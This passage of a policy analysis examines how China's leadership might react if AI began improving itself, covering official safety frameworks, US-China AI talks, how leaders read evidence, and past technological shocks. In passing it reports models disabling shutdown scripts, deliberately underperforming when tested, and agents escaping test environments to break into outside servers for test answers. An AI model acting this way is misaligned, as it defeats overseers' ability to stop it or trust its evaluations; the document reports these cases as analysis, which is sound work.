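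American actions seem to have had a larger effect. Triolo describes the new Five-Year Plan as sharper and more concerned with security than the previous one, which officials drafted before the main chip controls. Beijing responded to those controls by pushing harder to develop its own chips, which it already wanted to do. This is weak support for the provocation argument, because it shows that American pressure can make Chinese policy more urgent but not that it can create a race to AGI.

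Rendall and colleagues also concede that a nuclear power might risk war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. In that case the sudden jump in capability would itself be the provocation, and earlier American tact might make little difference.

### Evidence from calm times

Almost all the evidence for continuity comes from years in which AI was valuable but nobody had shown that it could give one country a lasting lead. Until it believed in such a lead, a government that would then mobilise could have the same plans as one that never would. Both might set adoption targets, fund eight frontier fields and let companies disperse their chips. ChinaTalk similarly cautioned that its verdict was a snapshot of early 2025, and said that a radical centralising of resources together with a change of tone could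 signal a shift.

ChatGPT did shock China, but the country could recover by ordinary means, and DeepSeek largely closed the gap in a little over two years. Leaders may have learned from this that American leads don't last. If so, they might keep their focus on practical use after the next surprise too, even if waiting had become a mistake.

The planners' statements of November 2026 are stronger evidence than anything from 2025 because they came about seven months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. But the commission called its press conference to discuss new sources of growth, so its officials would have talked about factories and mines regardless of what the Politburo Standing Committee was discussing that week.

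Evidence from calm times is a better guide to the first few months after a shock than to what would happen later. Officials would keep working towards their existing targets until the top leaders decided otherwise. China has more than 30 national pilot bases for AI applications, and the provinces have their own AI plans. But the Five-Year Plan would allow a change of direction. It already provides for a "new whole-of-nation system" and for unconventional measures on chips, and Xi could extend both to frontier models without rewriting the plan.

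## The case that Beijing would tighten control and seek international limits

The case for expecting tighter control is that Communist Party leaders fear rival centres of power at home and don't accept them. An AI system that people could no longer direct would be a rival, and so would a company that owned such a system and understood it better than any ministry did. On this view, leaders who learned that an AI was improving itself would first want to know who could stop it, and only then who was ahead in developing it.

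At home, officials would then require a licence to train or run the most capable models, restrict who could use them and make sure the state could shut them down. Abroad, they would try to persuade Washington to limit American labs too. Beijing would need both policies, because holding back only Chinese labs would let American labs pull further ahead, which would reduce the risk of an accident but increase the risk of defeat.

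More written evidence supports this forecast than supports mobilisation. Chinese officials have written repeatedly about *loss of control*, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. They have not publicly set a goal of reaching superintelligence first.

### How loss of control entered official documents

According to China Media Project (2024), AI safety moved rapidly up the party's agenda in July 2024, when the leadership included it in a major policy decision that had few specifics. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, provided more detail on 9 September, when it published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework had a diplomatic purpose from the start. In the English text, SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the committee says the framework is meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative,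 which the foreign ministry had announced the previous October.

*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) shows that the wording on loss of control hardened with each edition. In 2024 the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In September 2025 it added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first.

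State agencies drafted the 2025 edition with research organisations and leading companies, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). The edition added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website linked this principle to threats to human survival and the possibility of AI "breaking loose". In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

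In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, TC260 writes that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Two years earlier, the committee had treated this danger only as something it could not rule out. It still names no system that shows the trend, and it asks only for "attention and vigilance" in case the speed and direction of self-improvement escape human control.

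The committee was more concrete about misbehaviour, citing industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts and others that deliberately did worse when they detected a test. It also said that some models had broken out of their test environments into real outside systems, which fits the July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents that Reuters mentions. The committee concluded that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model or to trust its safety tests.

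Other parts of the framework favor faster AI development. Its opening principles call AI innovation the "first priority", but they also describe preventing risks as the starting point and the goal, so an official could quote them in support of either speed or caution. The framework lists foreign export controls as a risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software, so making more Chinese AI chips would count as a safety measure.

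Xi personally called for controls on AI in his Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026, where he asked how people can get along with thinking machines. He said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments must keep refining their measures against loss of control. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence, collected the relevant passages in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

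Two months later the committee repeated that list almost word for word in its third edition, which it also presented as part of the search for answers to Xi's questions. But the committee had already been writing about loss of control for nearly two years before the Shanghai speech. Specialists seem to have worked out the danger first, in technical documents, and Xi then made it safe for other officials to repeat their warnings. If so, new standards may indicate what leaders will say later.

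### What these documents oblige anyone to do

The framework is non-binding guidance. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar discussing the third edition in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. A Chinese AI company that needs the cyberspace regulator's approval for its next product has good reason to take it seriously.

Regulators can't yet measure everything they want to control. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data and technology centre, says China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Without routine tests for ordinary models, the government would struggle to decide which self-improving models were safe to license.

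The regulator and other agencies issued more specific guidelines for AI agents in May 2026. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions.

That last provision could matter a great deal to a lab that automates its research with agents running thousands of experiments a day. If a researcher had to approve every choice, the work could go no faster than the researcher. But the lab could argue that its researchers have the final say as long as they can overrule an agent at any time, and under that reading the provision would hardly slow the work. How much the guideline restrains self-improvement therefore depends on how strictly officials read it.

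China's binding rules have a larger gap. Companies register their services under the 2023 rules on generative AI, which apply to services for the public and exempt research that a company keeps to itself. A lab whose models were improving one another internally would have nothing to register until it released a product. The framework has a chapter of advice for model developers, but it isn't binding. A general AI law could close the gap, and Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation.

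The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 does bind officials, who must now monitor AI safety risks as they do other hazards. Chinese emergency planning generally puts local governments in charge first and moves command upwards as an incident grows. This would suit an AI accident with a location and victims, such as an agent disabling a city's hospital computers, much better than a runaway research programme. No county official would know that a lab's models were improving too quickly, and by the time the effects reached a hospital, an emergency response might be too late to contain them.

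Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, similarly argues in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* that existing Chinese approaches treat AI like an ordinary social risk. He wants the state to plan instead for an AI "Chernobyl accident", with safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and backup systems prepared in advance. The article shows that a researcher at the party's own school could publish an argument for preparing for catastrophe, though one student's views are no guide to what the Politburo thinks.

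Like the *Qiushi* article, these official documents do not call for a pause in AI development, and they set no limit on how capable a model may become. China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated, although Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. For the forecast of tighter control to come true, Beijing would have to go well beyond its present rules. However, the cyberspace regulator already approves products and could ask for the same power over models that companies use only internally.

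### Talks with Washington

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was valuable but easy to make, because neither government was asking for AI to have that control. It also did not affect how either country develops AI.

Xi and President Trump went a little further during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, when their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which have nearly identical wording.

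The main difference is the name, which was "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for the White House and "AI Dialogue" for the Chinese government. Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the name doesn't mean the two sides agreed to discuss machines that surpass people. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but Chinese officials kept their own.

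An incident channel would be useful if an AI agent escaped from a lab in one country and damaged a network in the other. Officials could call to say that nobody had ordered an attack and explain how to stop the agent. The channel would help much less with self-improvement that had not yet caused an incident, because neither government promised to tell the other how quickly its labs were advancing.

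The Associated Press reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement gave few details. It also quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management was an attempt to keep the relationship stable beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. If Wang is right, the summit's main achievement was to give officials someone to call, which matters more in a sudden crisis than a well-worded declaration.

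The two sides' accounts diverged after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, according to jacquesthibs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific. He said both leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

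The official Chinese report mentions no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), only Xi raises the subject, saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report says Trump also proposed more cooperation on "super intelligence", in a list with farm products and energy. A Chinese reader would conclude that Xi had discussed AI as a danger while Trump had treated it as a business matter.

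Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a military commitment, or Xi may have made the commitment and preferred not to publish it. The first explanation is somewhat more likely, because when the two governments reached an agreement in September, both released the text. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

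Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said after the trip that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and an agreement on military AI, but Chinese leaders might well see one. If they believed Washington would discuss safety only while keeping China behind, they would have less reason to hold back their own labs in the hope of a deal. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

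### Cheap words and costly rules

A sceptic would say that China, in second place, loses nothing by urging restraint. Any limit on the most advanced AI would hold back American labs before Chinese ones, and in the meantime the appeal makes China look responsible to the rest of the world. China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Three years later, no Chinese rule defined a critical moment or gave anyone the power to order a stop. While officials warned about recursive self-improvement, Chow found Chinese companies pursuing it.

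MIRI's collection of official statements can't settle this. MIRI chose statements that suggest Beijing is willing to cooperate, and most of them come from speeches to foreign audiences, where officials risk the least by saying such things.

But when Anthropic called for slower AI development in 2026, the *Global Times*, a party newspaper, attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. A government that wanted to slow the leader down, or was eager for international limits, should have welcomed the call, so the attack counts somewhat against the control forecast. Perhaps the editors suspected that a slowdown would leave China in second place for good, which is a reasonable worry because restraint carries that risk for the country behind. However, one newspaper's hostility is weak evidence of what Xi would accept from an American president.

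China's domestic rules are the better reply to the sceptic. Chinese companies spend time and money on registration, safety tests and the controls that the agent guidelines require, and very few foreigners notice. If Beijing only wanted to impress other countries, it could have made speeches without imposing these rules. It also kept adding requirements in 2026, when the economy was weak and government planners wanted AI in every industry.

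The rules impose real burdens, but mainly on products. Factories want AI agents that their staff can interrupt, so a rule requiring this may even help developers sell them. Many of the older rules exist to control political content, and would exist even if nobody had ever worried about runaway AI. The rules are good evidence that Beijing will make some sacrifices to control how people use AI, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a Chinese lab from training a better model.

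Open-weight models would be a harder test. TC260 warns in the framework that users can strip the safeguards from these models and that developers can't repair every copy after download. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government testing environment, so loss of control is no longer only an American problem. If leaders took the danger as seriously as TC260 does, they would eventually have to stop companies from publishing their most capable models. China would then lose much of the foreign influence it has gained through open models.

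Beijing's response would also depend on where the breakthrough happened. If a Chinese lab made it, Beijing could tighten control immediately but would have less reason to seek limits that would give up its new lead. If an American lab made it, Beijing would badly want limits but could offer little in return except restraint by labs that were already behind. The forecast that Beijing would both impose strict control at home and seek a bargain abroad is most plausible if the two countries come close to self-improving AI at about the same time, or if an accident frightens both governments at once.

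## Whether leaders would recognise self-improvement if it happened

All three forecasts assume that leaders know AI has begun to improve itself. They might not know, or they might hear about it and mistake it for something familiar. Beijing would then continue with AI Plus by default, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether leaders had deliberately chosen to do so.

### What outsiders could see

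A self-improving system would give few outward signs. The work would happen on a company's own computers, and its first effect would be faster research. Outsiders would notice only later, when products improved or new models came out more often, and both have ordinary explanations. A lab that doubles its pace of releases may have automated its research, but it may also have bought more chips or started selling less polished models. A lab could also keep its strongest model for its own researchers, where outsiders wouldn't see it.

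The people who can observe AI self-improvement directly often gain if others believe in it. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was getting closer to recursive self-improvement and asked for the option of a temporary global pause. Chow notes that critics have called such warnings marketing hype. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Anthropic later raised existential dangers in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. An analyst in Beijing could read the prospectus as marketing, because a company selling shares wants its technology to sound powerful, or as a sincere warning, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. That legal risk means a warning there deserves more weight than one in a blog post.

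A resignation is more persuasive still, because the person gives something up. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. But a foreign government can learn from his departure only that one insider was sincerely alarmed, not how fast the research is going.

### How leaders fit new facts to old beliefs

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that capable leaders misread evidence because they interpret it through what they already believe. This is usually reasonable, since most evidence about other countries is ambiguous and nobody can rethink everything every day. But people who hold a belief firmly can fit almost any fact to it. Jervis also thought that people explain away contrary evidence that comes in small pieces, though the same evidence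 might change their minds if it arrived all at once.

Self-improvement would probably happen gradually. A lab might report that AI writes most of its code, and a few months later that AI designs most of its experiments. Each report would be only a little more impressive than the last, so none would force anyone to reconsider a national plan.

Some beliefs that would lead leaders to discount reports of AI self-improvement appear in party journals. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (Yang Jianlei, June 2026) describes AI as a tool of production with no independent will. The essay appeared in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister publication of the party journal *Qiushi*. Yang warned that panic about machines replacing people, or blind faith in algorithms, could lead to "strategic misjudgement". The essay also predicts that AI will move from cyberspace into the physical world, where Chinese factories give the country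 an advantage. A reader who accepted all this would tend to see reports of runaway AI in California as the kind of panic or blind faith Yang warned about.

Another article uses the language of self-improvement without showing that AI is doing the research. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, published in *Qiushi* in May 2026, Yu Xiaohui wrote that AI was moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution". Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, so officials have reason to listen. But the article's only evidence is that leading models now improve every few weeks instead of every few months, and that they have become much larger.

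Yu concludes optimistically that, because each generation is so short, leading Chinese companies can often catch up on key technologies, or overtake, within one or two generations. In the argument for mobilisation, by contrast, faster progress increases the leader's advantage. Both could be true at different times, because short generations help a follower while ideas leak and products are easy to copy, but hurt it once the leader's private models are producing the ideas.

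Productivity is another familiar test. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an essay in which the scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that American spending on AI has brought few gains outside the technology sector. Jiang may be right about the economy, but the gains from an AI that had just begun to speed up AI research would also appear inside that sector first, so anyone using this test would see early self-improvement as a disappointment.

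Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans fit every safety incident and every solved mathematical problem into a story about AGI being close, whereas China's leaders judge new evidence without assuming that conclusion. But Jervis argues that everyone interprets evidence through some prior story, and China's leaders start from one about industry. That probably makes them slower than Americans to raise a false alarm, but also slower to recognise rapid self-improvement if it happened.

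Jervis also wrote that governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. This habit could lead Beijing to make the opposite mistake and react to a breakthrough that hadn't happened. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Mei Yang (2026) wrote in the title of a commentary that the United States is turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. This is partly right, since Washington does treat AI as a contest. But a reader who took American policy for a single plan could also mistake a company's boast for a leaked state secret.

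### How the news would reach the top

Leaders don't read research papers, so what they learn about AI research depends on who briefs them. The most formal channel is the Politburo study session, where an expert lectures the leadership and Xi then speaks. By May 2026 Xi had chaired two on AI, in 2018 and April 2025. Sessions more than six years apart can shape how leaders think about a technology, but they would be a poor way to warn them of an emergency.

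Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo in 2025. Qian calls the briefing the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence with top leaders. In Zheng's view, a machine with AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act in them and adapt to them. In July 2025 he described a self-improving loop, in which a system breaks a goal into tasks, carries them out and uses the results to refine its own behaviour. Official accounts of study sessions report Xi's remarks but not the lecture, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Politburo heard about such loops.

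Academicians and other senior scientists have more frequent contact with officials, but they disagree with one another, so a leader could find a respected scientist to support almost any opinion the leader already held. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, which *China Daily* ran in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026). Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University reports in *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas* (2026) that some scholars treat superintelligence as a media story with a touch of entertainment, a view Yang finds too narrow.

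Scientists also have research programmes to protect. Zhu Song-Chun, dean of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* that most company people who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the word to raise funds. He may well be right, but his institute is developing a rival approach, a simulated child called Tong Tong that now does household chores and errands in a virtual town. If a company got a language model to improve itself, an adviser who had spent years on Tong Tong would have to tell leaders that someone else's method had worked.

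Company founders know most about what their own systems can do. Some are ambitious in private. Thompson reports that a transcript leaked from a closed investor meeting in May 2026 shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Founders have reason to exaggerate because they want money and chips. But DeepSeek's success reportedly brought its investors and staff under official scrutiny, which gives founders a reason to keep quiet.

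Suppliers have interests as well. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that worried American companies, and suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". Xu acknowledged the need for balance, and his point about experience is reasonable, but Huawei has a commercial interest because it makes the chips that developers would need to speed up.

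Leaders might rely on intelligence to learn of self-improvement at an American lab. Peter Mattis, a specialist on Chinese intelligence, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2016 that a specialised bureaucracy catalogues technical information and passes it on, and that spies do not run most of China's collection of foreign science and technology. If that is still true, China's largest channel works best for published research, and a lab's unpublished use of AI to improve AI would appear there last. A spy or a hacker might find it sooner.

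Even if spies stole evidence of self-improvement, someone would have to understand it. Mattis's *Beyond Spy vs. Spy* describes intelligence services as bureaucracies that process information for the government. A stolen chart of research productivity would pass through several offices before anyone senior saw it, and each office would have to decide whether it mattered. Security officials' job is to look for threats, and their minister warned in September 2026 that AI could endanger party rule, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). They would therefore be more likely to pass on a warning of danger than a chart of research productivity.

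State media publish quickly when they have a story to tell. On 19 July 2026, two days after Xi's speech in Shanghai, *Qiushi*'s website published *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary explaining Xi's line that AI, like a fine horse, should run both fast and steadily. The specific risks in it are biased algorithms, narrow information feeds and misuse of data. Five days later the same site published a commentary whose opening line was that what people had long feared had finally happened.

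In between, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face, which they had worked out might hold material about the test. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) compared them to a student who climbs out of the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. The two commentaries had different authors and purposes, so the contrast isn't proof, but it fits Jervis's point about evidence that arrives all at once. The party's website carried a commentary within days on an accident with a culprit and a victim, whereas a gradual rise in research speed would give a commentator little to write about.

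### Intelligence that needs a body

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab makes the most developed argument that Beijing might discount reports that AI was improving its own code. Qian finds that many Chinese scientists and executives expect AI to improve itself by learning from acting in the physical world, not by rewriting its code in a data centre.

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has described this loop. First, developers build a "brain" that can handle language and images and predict what will happen next in its surroundings. Then they give it hands and feet. The machine acts, compares the result with its prediction and adjusts its own model before trying again. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has argued for giving the machine a body because stored data contains only what people have already expressed, so a machine that learns from nothing else will eventually run out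 of new things to learn.

This loop is much slower than the American one. A program can run thousands of experiments overnight, but a robot has to pick up each cup in real time, and someone has to build the robot. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s, expects AI to learn in three stages, by interacting first with people, then with a virtual world and finally with the physical world. A leader who accepted this view might hear that an American lab had automated its research and conclude that the Americans were still at the second stage.

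Whether that would be a mistake depends on what the software loop needs. AI research takes place mostly on computers, and the Claude agents that beat two human researchers on a safety problem had no bodies. A loop could therefore speed up AI research a great deal even if Zhang Bo is right that full human-level intelligence requires physical experience. The embodied view is a reason to doubt that such a system could soon run a factory, but much less of a reason to doubt that it could design a better model, which might then make robots easier to train.

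Qian suspects that the theory suits China's circumstances. Chinese companies are short of computing power but strong in robotics, so they have good reason to prefer a route to AGI that depends more on robots than on chips. Qian has the same suspicion about Americans, who have plenty of chips and fewer factories. This doesn't make either theory wrong, but it means China's leaders would hear the one that suits China from people who sincerely believed it.

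Some evidence suggests that these ideas reach official documents. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 groups embodied AI, agents and "swarm intelligence" in the same passage as its half-sentence on AGI, and promises to develop general and industry-specific models side by side. Qian points out that two prominent scientists had already described the path to AGI in these terms, one in 2024 and the other in 2025. But the resemblance might only mean that planners and scientists were following the same industry. Chinese scientists and companies also don't share a single view. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, thinks large models will remain the core of whatever comes next, and DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots.

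### Self-improvement under other names

Qian's other argument is about self-improvement loops inside China. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, published work on a system that records how AI agents use tools on real tasks and feeds those records back into training. The better-trained agents then produce better records. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop", and the same system found the new neural-network designs mentioned earlier. MiniMax, the company whose AI was writing 80% of its new code, said it was coming close to "infinite agent scaling".

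Qian says that, by most technical readings, both were attempting recursive self-improvement, though neither used the term or its Chinese equivalent. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. A company automates its coding to save money, whatever it believes about AGI. The Shanghai institute depends on the state, so it predictably presented its research as a contribution to the AI Plus targets. But this wording can obscure self-improvement from Beijing as well as from foreign analysts. An official reading the institute's report would see progress towards a deployment target, and might never ask how quickly the AI was improving itself.

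Neither case proves that a Chinese lab was close to runaway self-improvement. A hundred new designs are useful only if some are better than the old ones. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to who is ahead, since MiniMax reported 80% in February and Anthropic reported a similar share for May, when American labs had the stronger models.

Companies, at least, have since begun to use the term openly. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Chow reports that the room was full of major policymakers and investors. By November, when Zhipu was planning its "fully self-training" model, Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Thompson adds that Chinese researchers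 are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, systems that could govern their own improvement without people.

So officials can't have missed the phrase, but it is less certain what they take it to mean. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Someone who believes this can welcome self-improvement as a cheaper way to build a machine as good as a skilled employee, and not see it as a national emergency. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese companies take both AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most observers believe, but that they see themselves as fast followers who can use American work on safety and security. A founder with that outlook would have little reason to warn the Politburo about a lab in California.

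### "Fearmongering" and the "intelligence explosion"

Official reactions in the autumn of 2026 seem contradictory. Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering", according to Thorbecke, and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. The *Global Times* had attacked Anthropic's call for slower development as a "Cold War" tactic. But on 16 November, *Qiushi* warned about an "intelligence explosion".

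The contradiction mostly disappears if we separate the danger from the proposed remedy. A Chinese official can believe both that AI might escape human control and that Americans use this fear to keep China in second place. Zhong's July commentary combined the two views. It reported Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI would escape control completely, included the view of the sceptic Yann LeCun, and said that more and more people saw the risk as real. It then blamed Washington for letting the market lead and opposed countries that put their own security above everyone else's. The *Global Times* was not consistently dismissive either. In September it reported three Anthropic researchers' warnings that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates that report, and the opening passage of the translation does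 not mention Cold War tactics.

How alarming the *Qiushi* article is depends partly on how the phrase *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) is read. *Zhineng* means intelligence. *Baofa* is the ordinary word for a volcanic eruption or the outbreak of an epidemic, and writers also use it for a boom. The word for a bomb exploding is *baozha*. In the June essay, Yang uses *baofa* for the rise of deep learning, which was rapid but not a runaway process. The phrase alone therefore doesn't show that the *Qiushi* article is about an "intelligence explosion" as the mathematician Jack Good used the term in the 1960s, in which a machine improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence.

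The rest of the warning makes the stronger reading more likely. It describes an AI that develops goals at odds with human expectations and endangers human survival. People fear that outcome from Good's runaway machine, but it would be an odd thing to fear from an industry boom, so "explosion" is the better translation here. In a speech about smart factories, the same phrase could simply mean a boom.

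The editors of a Central Committee journal would not print such a sentence carelessly. But six months earlier they had printed Yu's article, which treats "self-evolution" as an opportunity to catch up. The two pieces show the range of what party writers may now say about AI that improves itself, and neither is an instruction. The November article could prepare leaders to recognise an AI slipping out of control, but it would do less to prepare them for an American lab that kept its AI under control and kept extending its lead.

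When the leadership adopts a new phrase, officials across the country usually start repeating it. On 1 December the *People's Daily* published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026), an article on safe and controllable AI by the head of Guangxi's provincial academy of social sciences. Zhang quotes Xi's Shanghai speech and lists loss of control among the risks, along with deepfakes and models that make things up, but doesn't mention the "intelligence explosion". Zhang had every reason to follow the current line and evidently didn't think the phrase was part of it, though one provincial scholar is a small sample and Zhang may have finished the article before *Qiushi*'s came out.

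## How governments have reacted to sudden technological shocks

In political science, a *focusing event* is one that suddenly draws a government's attention to a problem. John Kingdon introduced the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. No government has yet had to respond to AI that improves itself, so earlier technological shocks are the closest guide to how one might react.

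Kingdon thought that problems, proposed solutions and the political mood each develop at their own pace. Policy changes when someone connects them, and a focusing event makes this possible for a short time. But a solution has to be ready, and its supporters have often wanted it for years for other reasons. Kingdon also found that an event seldom changes policy alone and more often strengthens a concern that officials already had.

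Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term "focusing event" to events that are sudden, rare and harmful, and that leaders and the public learn about at the same time. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most of these events changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and interest groups often tried to widen or contain the debate.

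Events attract attention more easily than they change policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises one explanation, by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. They argue that a "policy monopoly" can control how people define an issue and who has a say in it. Policy then stays much the same for years, until something breaks the monopoly.

These theories come mostly from the United States and need some adjustment for China. Chinese leaders may learn of a shock before the public does, or keep it from the public. Those with solutions ready are mainly scientists, generals and ministries with access to top leaders. National humiliation can matter as much as physical harm, as it did in several of the cases below.

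### Hiroshima and Sputnik

Soviet spies began reporting on Western atomic bomb research in 1941. Stalin approved a small research effort during the war, but his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, suspected that some of the reports were disinformation. The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later Stalin put Beria in charge of a special committee that could take what it needed from the rest of the economy.

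Stalin believed that the American nuclear monopoly had upset the balance of power and would let Washington put pressure on him. In January 1946 he told Igor Kurchatov, scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, to work on a grand scale and not to look for cheap methods. In 1950 the CIA estimated that 330,000 to 460,000 people worked on the project, most of them in uranium mining. The country was recovering from a war that had killed about 27 million of its citizens, and it suffered a famine in 1946 and 1947. The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949.

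Stalin made the atomic bomb a top priority within two weeks of Hiroshima, after four years of secret reports had not led him to do so. Part of the reason was that the war with Germany had ended, since he had few resources to spare before May 1945. But Hiroshima also proved that a bomb would work, which no spy could do. By then Kurchatov had a laboratory and a detailed description from spies of the American plutonium bomb, which his team copied.

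On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which alarmed the American public but not President Eisenhower. Spy planes had given him a fair idea of Soviet missile strength, and he rejected most of a panel's advice to spend tens of billions of dollars more on missiles and fallout shelters. But within about four months he created a defence research agency, now called DARPA, and Congress set up NASA in the summer of 1958. A new education law provided about $1 billion over four years, much of it for science and languages.

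The Moon programme came later, under another president. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit, and a week later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed. Kennedy asked for a space project that the United States could win, and in May he proposed landing a man on the Moon, an idea NASA had already been studying. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, and NASA's share of federal spending peaked at more than 4%. Sputnik had led to new institutions, but it took further humiliations, and a president who cared more about them, to start the crash programme.

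### China's own bomb

China's nuclear weapons programme followed several years of military pressure rather than a single shock like Hiroshima. During the Korean War, American leaders had hinted at using nuclear weapons against China, and a crisis over Taiwan began in September 1954. On 15 January 1955 Mao met senior colleagues and two scientists, who brought a sample of Chinese uranium ore, and the leadership decided to build a bomb. In 1956 Mao said that China needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied. That year China also started a missile programme under Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States had recently deported.

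The plan at first depended on Soviet help. Moscow promised a sample bomb in 1957, broke the promise in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960. China was then suffering a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In 1961 some leaders wanted to slow the weapons programmes to save money. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the programmes, and others argued for continuing, and they won. In late 1962 a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai took charge, with authority over the ministries and provinces whose help the scientists needed.

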